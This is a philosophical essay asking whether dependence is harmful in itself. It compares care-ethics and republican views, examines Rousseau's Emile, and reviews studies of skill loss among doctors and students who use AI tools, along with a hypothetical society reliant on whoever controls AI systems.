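# Is dependence harmful in itself? Care ethics, interdependence and reliance on an AI controller

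## What dependence means and how to ask whether it harms

Dependence on other people is an old subject in moral and political philosophy. Everyone is born unable to survive alone, and many people become nearly as dependent again in illness or old age. In between, healthy adults rely on strangers for food, power and medicine. Philosophers disagree about whether anything is wrong with this. Some think needing another person is a loss in itself, which good treatment can reduce but not remove. Others think a dependent life can go as well as any other, and that when one goes badly, the fault lies with neglect, with helpers who take over decisions that are not theirs, or with providers who are accountable to nobody.

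Four cases help to compare these views. A parent feeds, cleans and watches over an infant. An adult with a physical impairment needs a personal assistant's help to wash and dress each morning before work. A city dweller buys bread but has never met the baker or the farmer. The last case is hypothetical: AI systems do most of the work in a society, and the population gets its food and housing from whoever controls those systems. This AI controller is the person, company or government that decides what the systems do and who receives what they produce.

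Much of the argument comes from two schools of thought, care ethics and republicanism. Care ethics is a family of moral theories that start from relations of giving and receiving care rather than from contracts between equals. Virginia Held, one of its main writers, puts at its centre the needs of "the particular others for whom we take responsibility" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*). In political philosophy, republicanism is the theory that a person is unfree when someone else holds unchecked power over their choices, even if the holder never uses it. Republicans call this domination. A standard example, explained in the same encyclopedia's *Domination* (2018), is the slaveholder who could interfere at any moment but chooses to leave the enslaved person alone.

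### What it is to depend

A depends on B for a good when the good matters to A, B can supply or withhold it, and A could get it elsewhere only with great difficulty or not at all. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) used a similar definition in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He held that A's dependence on B rises with A's investment in goals that B can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become available outside the relation. It also matters how hard the alternatives are to take up. An employee with other job offers close to home depends less on the present employer than one whose other offers would mean a long journey to work. Emerson specified only the direction of each effect and left the exact function to empirical research. Dependence therefore comes in degrees, and a person can meet one part of the definition strongly and another weakly.

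The infant's survival is at stake. The care ethicist Eva Feder Kittay (1995) argues that this kind of dependence does the most to undermine the fiction of a society of independent equals. The adult who needs an assistant to get dressed could manage one morning without help, but couldn't keep a job without it. Bread matters to the city dweller, but rice could replace it. The population in the AI case has nearly everything at stake.

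The power to withhold varies just as much. A parent can withhold care at any hour, restrained only by conscience, relatives and the law. The assistant can fail to turn up. A baker can refuse a customer, but the customer goes hungry only if every other food shop refuses too, and the shopkeepers have no motive to do that and no easy way to organise it. An AI controller might be able to cut off a whole district with one instruction, or it might first need the agreement of a court and a parliament. The case as described leaves this open.

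The alternatives also differ. The infant cannot look for another parent, though other adults may step in. The adult can call an agency or a sister, but that means spending money, starting late and perhaps being cared for by a stranger. The bread buyer can go to a shop on the next street. In the AI case, much depends on whether people could switch between several rival controllers or have only one, with no working farms to go back to.

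If any part of the definition is entirely missing, there is no dependence. In *Dependency*, Kittay responds to scorn for people who rely on government services by writing, "We might as well decry our dependence on air." Air is vital and has no substitute, but nobody supplies it and, in ordinary conditions, nobody can withhold it. On this definition, people therefore need air without depending on anyone for it. Much of the dispute is about whether the presence of a provider makes a moral difference.

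In political argument, "dependence" often has a narrower and more negative sense. The Centre for Social Justice, a British think tank, wrote in 2013 that economically dependent people "rely on welfare payments from the state to meet their basic needs". Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, quotes this line and objects that people who live on income from property also rely on a steady transfer from people who work. Anna-Bella Sicilia, in *What Does It Mean To Depend On Someone?* (2024), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, repeats the disability scholar Tom Shakespeare's example of the British royal family. Other people cook their meals and drive them around, and they use specialised schools and housing, but hardly anyone calls them dependent.

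Shakespeare's example shows that whether people are called dependent varies with their rank, and that the amount of help they get is a poor measure of dependence. The royals could replace a cook within the week, whereas the adult who needs an assistant might wait months for a new one. *Self-Reliance Versus the Welfare State* (Goodin, 1985) similarly distinguishes relying on state assistance from merely receiving it. A millionaire who collects a state pension does not rely on it.

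### Need, deprivation and independence

Dependence is easily confused with need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes basic needs as things that human beings must have to avoid harm. Some are standing needs, which people have even when those needs are satisfied, and others are unmet needs, which amount to deprivation. Everybody has a standing need for sleep, but others have a reason to offer a bed only to someone who has gone without it. Dependence and deprivation can each occur without the other, since a well-fed infant is about as dependent as a person can be but lacks nothing, and a castaway with no food is badly deprived but has nobody to depend on.

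People also depend on others for things they merely want. Sicilia's example is a friend who hides food to help someone keep up a misguided hunger strike, which works against the striker's need to eat. She would take need out of the definition. On her proposal, A depends on B when A thinks B ought to do some work for A and B accepts that expectation. A husband who can cook but expects his wife to have dinner ready then depends on her, if she accepts the expectation.

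On the three-part definition, he depends on her only a little, because he has an easy alternative. This is a real weakness, since the definition leaves out work that Sicilia wants people to notice. Her account has the opposite problem with the bread buyer, who has no expectations of any particular farmer that the farmer could accept or reject. The three-part definition seems better for asking about harm, because it includes what A stands to lose if B stops.

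Self-sufficiency means meeting one's needs without help. Independence of another's will means being able to act without needing anyone's permission or favour, and a person can have it while needing a great deal of help. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, prefers to call it "independency", to avoid suggesting self-sufficiency. *Independence as Relational Freedom* (Coffee, 2018) gives the examples of an old person entitled to a pension and a severely disabled person with a right to appropriate care. Neither is self-sufficient, but both are independent in Coffee's sense because they have by right what they might otherwise have had to ask for as charity. A person can also be self-sufficient without being independent. A serf who grew everything his household ate, for example, might still have needed his lord's permission to marry or move away.

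### Who needs whom

In a mutual relation each side depends on the other. Emerson equated B's power over A with A's dependence on B, so two people who need each other equally have equal power over each other. But he denied that these powers cancel out. Two casual friends may be as evenly matched as two people who cannot do without each other, but each of the inseparable pair can get the other to do far more. His example was Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, who committed a murder together in 1924. MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, spells out an appealing opposing view that if B can retaliate, B's threats may keep A's power in check.

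Most economic dependence runs in long chains. The bread buyer depends on a baker, the baker on a miller, the miller on farmers, and a farmer may one day depend on the hospital where the bread buyer works. No one in the chain has to be needed by the particular people they depend on. The word "interdependence" covers both these chains and pairs of people who depend on each other, and Cockburn finds it too vague for most purposes. It accurately describes a modern economy as a whole, but a tenant can't learn from it how much she and her landlord depend on each other.

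Dependence is one-way when one side needs the other but the other does not need it. The infant's dependence is one-way for food and safety, though parents may come to need the child in other ways. The adult and her assistant are somewhere in between, since the assistant needs the wages, and which of them needs the other more depends on the local labour market. A population that lived on the output of AI systems would be in one-way dependence if the controller had no use for its labour, purchases or votes.

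### Harm in itself and the removal test

Dependence is harmful in itself if being dependent makes a person worse off in some respect, leaving aside whatever it leads to. This follows a general distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "as such", and all other value is extrinsic. Harm divides in the same way. *What it means for an event to harm*, a paper on theories of harming, gives the examples of being in pain, which is harmful in itself, and smoking, which is harmful because of its effects, such as lung cancer.

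Something harmful in itself can still be worth accepting, as the pain of an injection is. So no list of the benefits of dependence can refute the claim that dependence is harmful in itself. A list of abused and neglected dependants does not prove the claim either, since dependence may have harmed them only through its effects, as smoking does.

We can use a removal test to check whether dependence itself is harmful, holding the dependence fixed and improving the provider. We assume that the provider is reliable, respectful and answerable to the people who depend on it, and ask whether they still have a complaint. A complaint that remains seems to be about dependence itself, while one that disappears was probably about something the assumptions removed. This test is more workable than comparing a dependent person with the same person in the same circumstances without the dependence. No such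 comparison exists for the infant. For the adult, it might be a morning with equipment in place of the assistant, but the effort, the company and the time would also change, and it would be hard to tell which change made the difference.

"Complaint" here means a reason, grounded in the dependent person's own interests, for wanting things to be otherwise. A person can have a complaint without voicing it, as infants can, and without accusing anyone. Domination is always a complaint against other people, which is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on it notes, the weather dominates nobody except in metaphor. But a person can be worse off through no one's fault, and we would miss that kind of harm if we looked only for someone to blame.

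The example of the adult and her assistant shows what the test is meant to separate. If the assistant doesn't come and the adult lies in bed until noon, she suffers a harm that only some providers cause. If the assistant drinks but by luck has never missed a morning, the adult has run a risk of harm. If the assistant does nothing wrong, has a secure job and is easy to hold to account, but the adult is still worse off because she can't start the day without someone else, then the dependence itself harms her.

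Philosophers disagree about whether a risk is itself a harm, even when nothing comes of it. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou describes the dominant view as holding that exposure to a risk of harm is not itself a harm, but defends the unpopular position that exposure to an unwanted risk can harm. Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, reaches a similar conclusion about objective risks, given a suitable understanding of objective probability. If they are right, dependence would harm people whenever it exposed them to risk. But the harm would come from the risk, not the dependence itself, and dependence does not always add to risk. A farmer who eats only what she grows may starve after one bad harvest, when a city dweller could buy bread made from someone else's wheat.

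The removal test can't be carried out completely, because the provider's ability to withhold is part of what dependence means. Nobody can remove that ability entirely and leave the dependence as it was, but it is possible to change how freely the provider may use it. Cockburn distinguishes "practical" dependence, in which getting the resource depends on somebody's decision, from "structural" dependence, in which rules and institutions deliver it without one. Coffee's pensioner is close to the structural end, because the clerk who handles the payment has no say over whether to make it. A legislature could still abolish the pension, however. The power to withhold is now more remote, slower to use and more public, but someone who objects to the power existing at all will reply that the test has not removed it.

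Answerability brings a similar problem. One way to make a provider answerable is to let recipients replace it, but by definition they depend less on a provider they can easily replace. The adult who can dismiss her assistant and hire another by Monday depends less on that assistant, but she still depends on having one. In her case, the test has to be about the lasting need for somebody's help. A sole AI controller may have no replacement, so answerability would have to come through courts, votes or some other way of contesting decisions and getting them changed.

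The reasoning also has a logical gap. A complaint can disappear when the provider becomes answerable even if dependence contributed to it, just as a fire goes out without oxygen even though it also needs fuel. Unchecked power over something people can easily get elsewhere does them little damage, so dependence and lack of accountability may together cause harm that neither would cause alone.

### Four positions

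The literature contains four positions on where the harm lies. One is that dependence itself harms the dependent person. Care ethicists typically reply that dependence is an ordinary condition of human life. Many writers on disability rights locate the harm in a lack of control over the help people receive, and republican theorists locate it in unchecked power. But these divisions are not strict, and *What is the problem of dependency?*, a paper on professional care, finds that care theorists have themselves tended to treat dependency as a problem about self-determination.

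If dependence is harmful in itself, a dependent person should still have a complaint even when the provider is perfect. On the other three positions she should not, but testing the disability-rights view requires the further assumption that she controls the help she receives. Without that assumption, an assistant could be punctual, courteous and subject to a complaints board while the person waiting in bed has no say over what time she gets up.

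## The case that dependence itself is harmful

If dependence is harmful in itself, something must be wrong with a dependent life even when the help is good. Four complaints might still apply in that case. A dependent person can lose everything if someone else fails. She has a reason to flatter whoever she needs, she loses abilities that others exercise for her, and she has lower status than the people who help her. All four complaints appear in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education that follows an imaginary boy and his private tutor.

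### Dependence on things and on people

In Book II, Rousseau separates dependence on things, "which is the work of nature", from dependence on people, "which is the work of society". He uses the word broadly, as Kittay does when she speaks of depending on air, so a person depends on the river he drinks from even though nobody can withhold it. Rousseau writes that dependence on things has no moral character and "does no injury to liberty and begets no vices". He says that dependence on people "gives rise to every kind of vice", and that through it master and slave deprave each other.

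Rousseau's idea of freedom partly explains why it matters so much whether a river or a neighbour supplies the water. The free man "desires what he is able to perform, and does what he desires". A river limits what a man can do, and he can fit his desires to that limit. But when a neighbour supplies the water, what the man can get depends on what the neighbour wants, so he has to bend his own will to someone else's. Rousseau applies this to the powerful as well. A king who rules through ministers is subject to them, and they are subject to their clerks and mistresses.

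The rest of Rousseau's answer is that people bear the nature of things patiently, but not another person's ill will. A child who is told that there is none left of something he wants accepts it, unless he suspects a lie. If someone refuses to give it to him, tears or charm might change that person's mind, and if they fail he has someone to hate. So Emile's tutor gives no orders and relies mostly on physical obstacles to limit what the boy can do. When the tutor does refuse something, he never changes his mind, and Emile soon stops trying to persuade him.

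Rousseau proposes the same cure for society. He wants law to replace the individual will, and the "general will", roughly the will of the citizens as a body, to be stronger than any one person. If no human power could break the laws of nations, "dependence on men would become dependence on things". People would then keep the advantages of social life without having to please or resent anybody. Coffee's pensioner comes fairly close to this, since the clerk cannot reward her for charm or punish her for rudeness. But pension law can be broken, and Rousseau's cure requires laws that nobody could break.

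This makes it hard to cite Rousseau in support of the view that dependence is harmful in itself. If law could make dependence on people harmless, the harm lay in depending on somebody's private will. But he also makes the stronger claim that whoever can't do without the help of others "becomes so far weak and wretched", which seems to be a complaint about needing help at all, whatever the law is like.

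### Exposure to another's failure

Even a kind provider can fail the person who depends on them. A devoted assistant, for example, can have a stroke on the way to work. Rousseau describes a child whose parents raise him as though he would never leave his room and would always have servants about him. If the boy takes one step down in the world, he is lost. Adults put themselves in a similar position when they come to need things far away. Rousseau says we spread ourselves over the whole world, and so "we may be wounded on every side". He gives the examples of a cheerful, healthy man who faints at the news in a letter, and merchants in Paris who lament a misfortune in the Indies.

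A secure provider removes most of this complaint. If an agency keeps trained replacements on call, the adult who needs help to dress has little to fear from one assistant's illness. Some risk remains, because no real provider is perfectly reliable. But a self-sufficient person runs risks too, and has nobody to step in if she breaks a leg at harvest time. Anyone who uses exposure as an objection to dependence in particular has to explain why a loss that comes through another person is worse than an equal loss that comes through an accident. Rousseau could answer that we resent people but not the weather. That seems true, but it concerns resentment rather than exposure, and a provider who blamelessly falls ill gives little cause for resentment.

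Rousseau's examples also include suffering that doesn't come from depending on other people. The letter might report a storm at sea, and then the man suffers because he cared about a ship, though no one has failed him. Rousseau's remedy for both kinds of exposure is to want less, until our desires match our powers. He recognizes a limit, since if our desires fell below our powers "part of our faculties would be idle". The adult with the assistant could reduce her exposure by giving up her job and staying in bed until she could dress alone. She would be safer from other people's failures, but she would have given up much of what she had to lose, so the added safety is hardly a reason to do it.

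### Flattery and command

Someone who can get what she needs only by pleasing another person will learn to please. Rousseau saw this in children whose parents demand obedience. They pretend to agree, hide their motives and lie to win rewards and avoid punishment. He was at least as worried about children who always get their way. Rich parents, he says, teach their children to say "If you please" when they mean "It pleases me". A child who has only to ask comes to regard everyone as his slave and any refusal as rebellion. Rousseau predicts that when this child grows up and the world stops obeying him, his tyranny will give way to servility and he will become "base, cowardly, and deceitful".

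The removal test gives different results for these two faults. Flattery helps only when the provider is free to respond to it. If a contract fixes the assistant's hours and the adult can complain without risking her care, she has little to gain from flattering the assistant. She may still be somewhat tempted, because an assistant can do the same tasks warmly or coldly and no contract can guarantee warmth. But people have the same reason to flatter colleagues and spouses, and few would count that as a harm of having them.

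A reliable and courteous provider does less to cure the habit of command, and one who is too eager to oblige may encourage it. On Rousseau's account, a provider who can refuse and mean it cures the habit. An assistant who can turn down an unreasonable demand without losing her job can do this. The provider needs less discretion to prevent servility but more to prevent imperiousness, so designing help that avoids both takes some care. Neither remedy requires the recipient to need less help.

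### Lost ability

Rousseau says that society has enfeebled man by "making his strength insufficient for his needs". The American essayist Ralph Waldo Emerson made the same complaint in *Self-Reliance* (1841), writing that civilised man has built a coach but lost the use of his feet, and owns a fine Geneva watch but can't tell the time by the sun. Neither writer measured this loss of ability. Researchers have recently begun to, mostly in people who use AI tools, because they can test the same skill with and without the tool.

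*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study that has drawn most attention. It followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a bowel examination. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 examinations. The software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations unaided. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

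Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, narrowly missing statistical significance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which reviews the published objections, also finds the lack of a significant fall difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill, but the fact that the result was so close to significance weakens that objection. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, however, hardly changed.

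Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than a few months earlier, when they had no software. Perhaps their own skill at spotting adenomas had declined so much that the software could not make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. A before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better design, in which teams receive a tool in random order and researchers later test them without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

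A Norwegian trial did not confirm that doctors lose skill after using detection software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. However, the less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and several of them did few examinations in the last phase.

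Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the measurements might reconcile the two results. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors may have lost attention more than skill, since doctors who expect to have help again soon may look less carefully without it, then start looking carefully again once the help is gone for good.

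Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though only for effects over minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in all. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had the answers and some alone. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, against 74% for those who had not. But the chatbot group probably retained more weak participants, because they could use the chatbot's answers to avoid being excluded. A second experiment, which tested everyone's ability beforehand, found a smaller gap of 71% against 77%. A third, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%. The chatbot groups also skipped more questions,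 though the difference was not significant in the second experiment.

In the second experiment, the people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the group without a chatbot. This doesn't show that hints are safe, because participants chose how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it scored 89%, well above the people who never had one. Ignoring a chatbot can't have improved their fractions, so the stronger participants presumably chose not to use it. The same kind of selection may have raised the score of the people who asked for hints.

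Other experiments have had similar results. In a randomised trial of 52 software developers, reported in *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the AI company Anthropic found that AI help lowered developers' comprehension scores, except when they used it for explanations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed. Their later skill was more closely related to how much of the reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they had asked for help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an earlier trial in school mathematics, in which a tutoring version of the AI largely avoided the harm caused by an unrestricted version.

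By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that earlier AI use hurt people after the assistant was removed, and some of their gains carried over. But its follow-up questions were about the task people had just finished with help, so it did not test whether they could do a new one. Together, the experiments make it likely that people who let a tool do their thinking do worse without it soon afterwards, though none shows that the effect lasts. Much of the effect may come from missed practice, since someone who copies twelve answers has practised little arithmetic.

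Suppose, though, that it does last. A perfect provider would not bring the skill back, and might speed its decline by never giving anyone an occasion to practise. Lost ability therefore passes the removal test more clearly than exposure or flattery does. But the division of labour has always had this effect. A city dweller who buys bread can't mill flour or thresh wheat, and few people would think her life has gone badly for that reason. The argument therefore needs a way to tell which lost skills matter. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), hopes that people will think about which skills they want to keep and which they are "willing to outsource".

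A loss of skill can do harm when the help might stop, as it did for the Polish doctors whenever the software was off. The people most at risk there were patients with undetected growths, so even a real loss of skill might have harmed the doctors very little. It can also do harm when the person needs the skill to check the helper. Someone who has never handled money can't tell that her assistant is overcharging her. A dependable and honest provider would prevent the harm in both cases, though not the loss of skill.

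Losing a skill, or never learning it, can harm a person even when the help never fails. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never masters fractions will be unable to learn algebra. A perfect calculator would not change that. Some activities are also worth doing for their own sake. "To live is not to breathe; it is to act," Rousseau writes in Book I, adding that living means making use of our organs, senses and faculties. A man who loved to cook and has forgotten how, because someone else has cooked for him for twenty years, has lost part of his life even if the dinners were excellent. He would have grounds for complaint however good the cook was, unless the cook sometimes let him use the kitchen.

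This is the best case for the view that dependence itself harms, but it doesn't quite establish it. By the definition in the previous section, a person who has kept a skill still has an alternative and so depends very little. A doctor who detects growths equally well with the software off uses it without depending on it. Losing the skill turns use into dependence, so the loss is at least as much a cause of dependence as a result of it. Also, not every dependent person loses a skill. Infants have none to lose, and the adult who can't dress unaided may never have been able to. Because her assistant dresses her, she has more strength left for the abilities she uses at work, so if living is acting, the help lets her live more.

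### Standing below the helper

Rousseau wants the tutor to lend Emile only as much strength as freedom requires, so that the boy receives help "with a sort of shame" and looks forward to "the honour of self-help". He assumes that needing help makes a person less than the one who gives it, even when good manners spare the recipient's feelings. If that is right, the complaint against dependence should still hold under the removal test, which improves the provider but leaves the need unchanged.

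It is hard to say what "less" means. It can't mean lower social rank, because kings need a great deal of help and still rank above the people who dress them. Rousseau replies that "the very kings themselves are but children", pampered people who mistake care for homage. But on that view, anyone who is less capable than someone else at something stands below that person. A surgeon would stand below her plumber when she needs a burst pipe fixed and above him when he needs his appendix removed. Standing of this sort changes too often, and in too many directions, to explain why anyone should mind being below someone else.

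The shame in Rousseau's example doesn't show that needing help lowers a person's standing, though he might appeal to it as evidence. Careful education produced that shame, and a tutor with a different view of need could presumably raise a boy who accepted help calmly. People do feel ashamed of needing help, often acutely, and the feeling hurts, but they may be wrong about their standing.

A better version of the argument rests on power. Even a courteous helper can withhold what the other person needs. The political philosopher Niko Kolodny treats subordination, which means standing below another person in rank, power or regard, as something to object to in its own right. But when two people need each other equally, each may be able to withhold something vital without either being subordinate. The objection is then to unequal power, which dependence often but not always brings.

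### A care-ethical reply to Rousseau

Symmes Avendaño (2025), in *Una crítica de la noción de dependencia humana en el Emilio*, denies that Rousseau's self-sufficient man could exist. The earlier objections assumed that he could and asked whether other people are worse off than he is. Drawing on Kittay, she argues that human beings become able to think, speak and take responsibility only by depending on other people. She quotes the philosopher Annette Baier, who holds that persons are essentially "second persons" who learn to be persons by growing up with others. On this view, dependence comes before freedom and helps to produce it.

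Her evidence includes children who grew up with almost no human company. Most such children never acquire more than a small child's language. One of them, Victor of Aveyron, was nine or ten when people found him in the woods of southern France. He went on all fours and seemed not to feel the cold. She contrasts these children with Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months. Keller had little means of communication until her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived when Keller was seven, and she later called that day the birth of her soul.

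These cases offer some support for Symmes Avendaño's argument, but not enough. Some parents may have abandoned such children because the children were already disabled. Keller had depended on her family for everything throughout those seven years. Sullivan taught her language, so her story shows the value of a good teacher more directly than the value of dependence.

Rousseau could also accept most of the argument. He writes that we are born helpless and need aid, and that without childhood our species would have died out. He thinks a child "must be dependent, but he must not obey", and he approves of a "mutual dependence" that should arise from the child's weakness and the parents' affection. He could add that a stage can be necessary and still be worth leaving, just as falling is part of learning to walk but not something adults should keep doing.

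This reply does not answer Symmes Avendaño's further argument that people mature by accepting the claims others make on them. She objects that the tutor bans the words "duty" and "obligation" from Emile's vocabulary and so leaves him unable to care for anyone. Rousseau could say that the ban covers only the years before the age of reason, when he thinks children cannot understand such words. He also holds that a man who had never suffered would be incapable of tenderness, so he does want Emile to respond to other people's pain. She replies, in effect, that such compassion is an instinct and requires little of a person once it becomes a burden.

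Care ethics and Rousseau disagree most sharply about what dependence leads to. Symmes Avendaño follows Kittay in using "domination" for power that someone exercises against another's interests and without moral legitimacy, a narrower sense than the republican one, which includes power nobody uses. She writes that care ethics treats domination as a danger people must guard against in every caring relation, while Rousseau thinks it is unavoidable wherever people depend on each other. The same contrast appears in views of trade. She notes that Adam Smith saw trade as a chance for mutual sympathy to grow, while Rousseau saw corruption in it. "Unavoidable" is probably too strong, given what Rousseau says about law and about affectionate parents. But he doesn't explain how an ordinary adult could need a particular person's help without being harmed by it.

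Her most damaging point is that Emile depends on his tutor's will for nearly everything. The tutor is trying to keep him from depending on anyone's will, but he does this by arranging the boy's surroundings, deciding which obstacles he will meet and hiding that he has done so. Rousseau says openly that no subjection is so complete as one that keeps the appearance of freedom. A child who receives an order can see who gave it and argue, but it would never occur to Emile to object, because he takes the tutor's decisions for facts of nature.

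## The care ethicists' case that dependence is an ordinary condition

Kittay, on whom Symmes Avendaño draws in her reply to Rousseau, came to the subject of dependence through her daughter Sesha. In *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, Kittay (2011) explains that Sesha has mild cerebral palsy, a seizure disorder and a severe intellectual disability. At 40, Sesha could not speak, read or write, and she needed help with everything she did. She loved music, baths, good food and company. Kittay expected Sesha's total dependence to change very little. She thinks Sesha already has a good life, which would be impossible if a good life required independence. She also thinks that philosophers who treat independence as the standard have misdescribed everyone's life, including Sesha's.

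### From the dependent person to the carer

Kittay made the argument at length in *Love's Labor* (1999). She starts with the dependence of infants and of people who are ill or very old. She calls this dependence inevitable because human bodies cause it under any social arrangements. She distinguishes it from dependence that a society creates, as when a disabled man could earn his living with the right support but has to live on welfare because nobody provides it.

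She then turns to how political philosophers picture society. In the social contract tradition, free and equal adults who can look after themselves agree on terms for living together. John Rawls, the best-known modern writer in that tradition, described equal citizens as people able to take part in social cooperation over a complete life. No one does quite that, since everyone needs care in infancy and may need it again in old age. The picture leaves out people who can't cooperate on these terms and the people who look after them. A man can seem independent because a woman is at home caring for his children and his ageing mother, but the theory doesn't account for her work.

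The carer, whom Kittay calls a dependency worker, then becomes dependent too. An infant can't wait for care until she gets home from work, so she has less time to earn money and finds it harder to leave a bad job or a bad marriage. If she lives on her husband's wages, they matter more to her than before and would be harder for her to replace, so by the three-part definition she has come to depend on him. The legal theorist Martha Fineman calls this derivative dependency, as opposed to the inevitable dependency of the person who needs the care. Wu (吳, 2005), in *依靠與平等* ("Dependence and Equality"), traces part of Kittay's argument to Fineman's work on mothers and children. Kittay also learned this from looking after her daughter Sesha, who is almost totally dependent. In *Disability, dependency, and care*, an interview with the podcast Careful Thinking, she describes how this made her need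 other people's help, both for Sesha and for herself.

Whoever helps the carer will need support in turn. Kittay calls this chain nested dependencies, and she calls society's responsibility for sustaining it *doulia*, after the doula, who looks after a woman who has just given birth so that the mother can look after the baby. Since the baby can't repay the mother and the mother may never repay the doula, Kittay places the obligation on society at large. She bases it on the fact that each of us is some mother's child and is alive because somebody thought us worth caring for. *Love's Labor* applies this principle to American policy on welfare and family leave, where Kittay thinks lawmakers failed women by overlooking the work of care.

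She has since become less sure who should provide the support. In the Careful Thinking interview she says she once saw the state as the "ultimate form of doulia", but that this "might not be good given the structure of power". She would now keep the state at some distance from the caring relationship. She is also interested in communities whose members care for one another, though she notes that disabled people who do this often still need a non-disabled person nearby.

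Another worry is that the dependent person is overlooked in this chain of support. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) objects that Kittay's scheme creates two tiers of justice by treating the caring relationship as private and prior to politics. The paper would start instead from the disabled person's own membership of the political community. Wu finds a similar difference between Kittay and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. Nussbaum wants each individual to have certain basic capabilities, while Kittay expects carer and dependant to adjust to each other and compromise. The difference affects whether an adult who needs help to dress has her own claim to an assistant or benefits only because the public supports whoever already dresses her. Kittay's 2011 article partly meets the objection, since it defends attendants, equipment and suitable housing as entitlements of disabled people.

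### When provision counts as care

Kittay uses "care" for a kind of work, for an attitude and for a virtue. The work can go on without the attitude, but she thinks it will then go badly, because a carer who isn't paying attention won't notice what the other person needs. She also requires that the person be able to take up what the carer offers, and in the interview she says that care has to be "completed" by being received. "Unless the provisions are appropriate, they are not care," she writes. Laws against discrimination and guarantees of equal opportunity have greatly helped many disabled people, but Sesha can't use them to support herself.

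The political theorist Joan Tronto built a similar check into *Moral Boundaries* (1993), which divides care into four phases. Someone notices a need, someone accepts responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the recipient responds. Suppose a council learns that old people are eating badly, pays for hot lunches and sends a van to deliver them every day. If one man has no teeth and the lunch is steak, he will still be hungry, and the council will find out only if someone looks at what he leaves on the plate.

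A person can take up help without controlling it. The old man could swallow soup that he hates and would never have ordered. Kittay has reason not to require more than this, since requiring informed choice would exclude Sesha, who can respond to what people do for her but can't direct an assistant in words.

The uptake requirement excludes bad or unsuitable provision from care, which makes "care does not harm its recipients" nearly true by definition. This shows little about whether dependence is harmful, because a neglected infant is fully dependent and receives no care. The requirement is better understood as a demanding standard for providers, which specifies what a good provider would have to do under the removal test. It doesn't settle whether a person who receives such care still has some complaint about needing it.

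### Universal and harmless

Kittay's argument for public support, or doulia, doesn't need dependence to be harmless, because each step works about as well for illness, which is plainly harmful. Illness, like dependence, is universal, and a theory that pictured society as made up only of healthy adults would overlook both the sick and their nurses. Nurses wear out and need support, and society owes something to them and to the sick. If anything, the public might owe more to dependent people and their carers if dependence were a hardship.

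Everyone depends on others at some time, which weakens one of Rousseau's complaints. When he calls a person who needs others weak and wretched, he compares that person with somebody who needs nobody, and no human being has ever lived a whole life like that. An infant isn't worse off for lacking an independence that no infant could have. But a woman who needs help to wash after a stroke can compare this year with last year, and she may reasonably think she has lost something, even if many other people have lost it too.

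The point that everyone depends on others is more useful against shame. Emile's tutor taught him to be embarrassed when he accepted help, as though needing it were a personal failing. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre described what he called the virtues of acknowledged dependence, which include the ability to receive well. A person with these virtues can be grateful without finding gratitude a burden, and courteous to a helper who gives gracelessly. Kittay uses MacIntyre's phrase for what she learned from Sesha. She thinks that once people see dependence as part of being human, they can begin to face their "fear and loathing" of it, and of disability.

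The case that dependence is ordinary supports the conclusion that it is not shameful, which is different from the conclusion that it is not harmful. A broken leg hurts even though it is not shameful. Someone who felt no embarrassment about needing an assistant might still be annoyed at having to wait for one every morning. A society that stopped teaching people to be ashamed of dependence would spare dependent people the pain of shame, but not any harm that comes from dependence itself.

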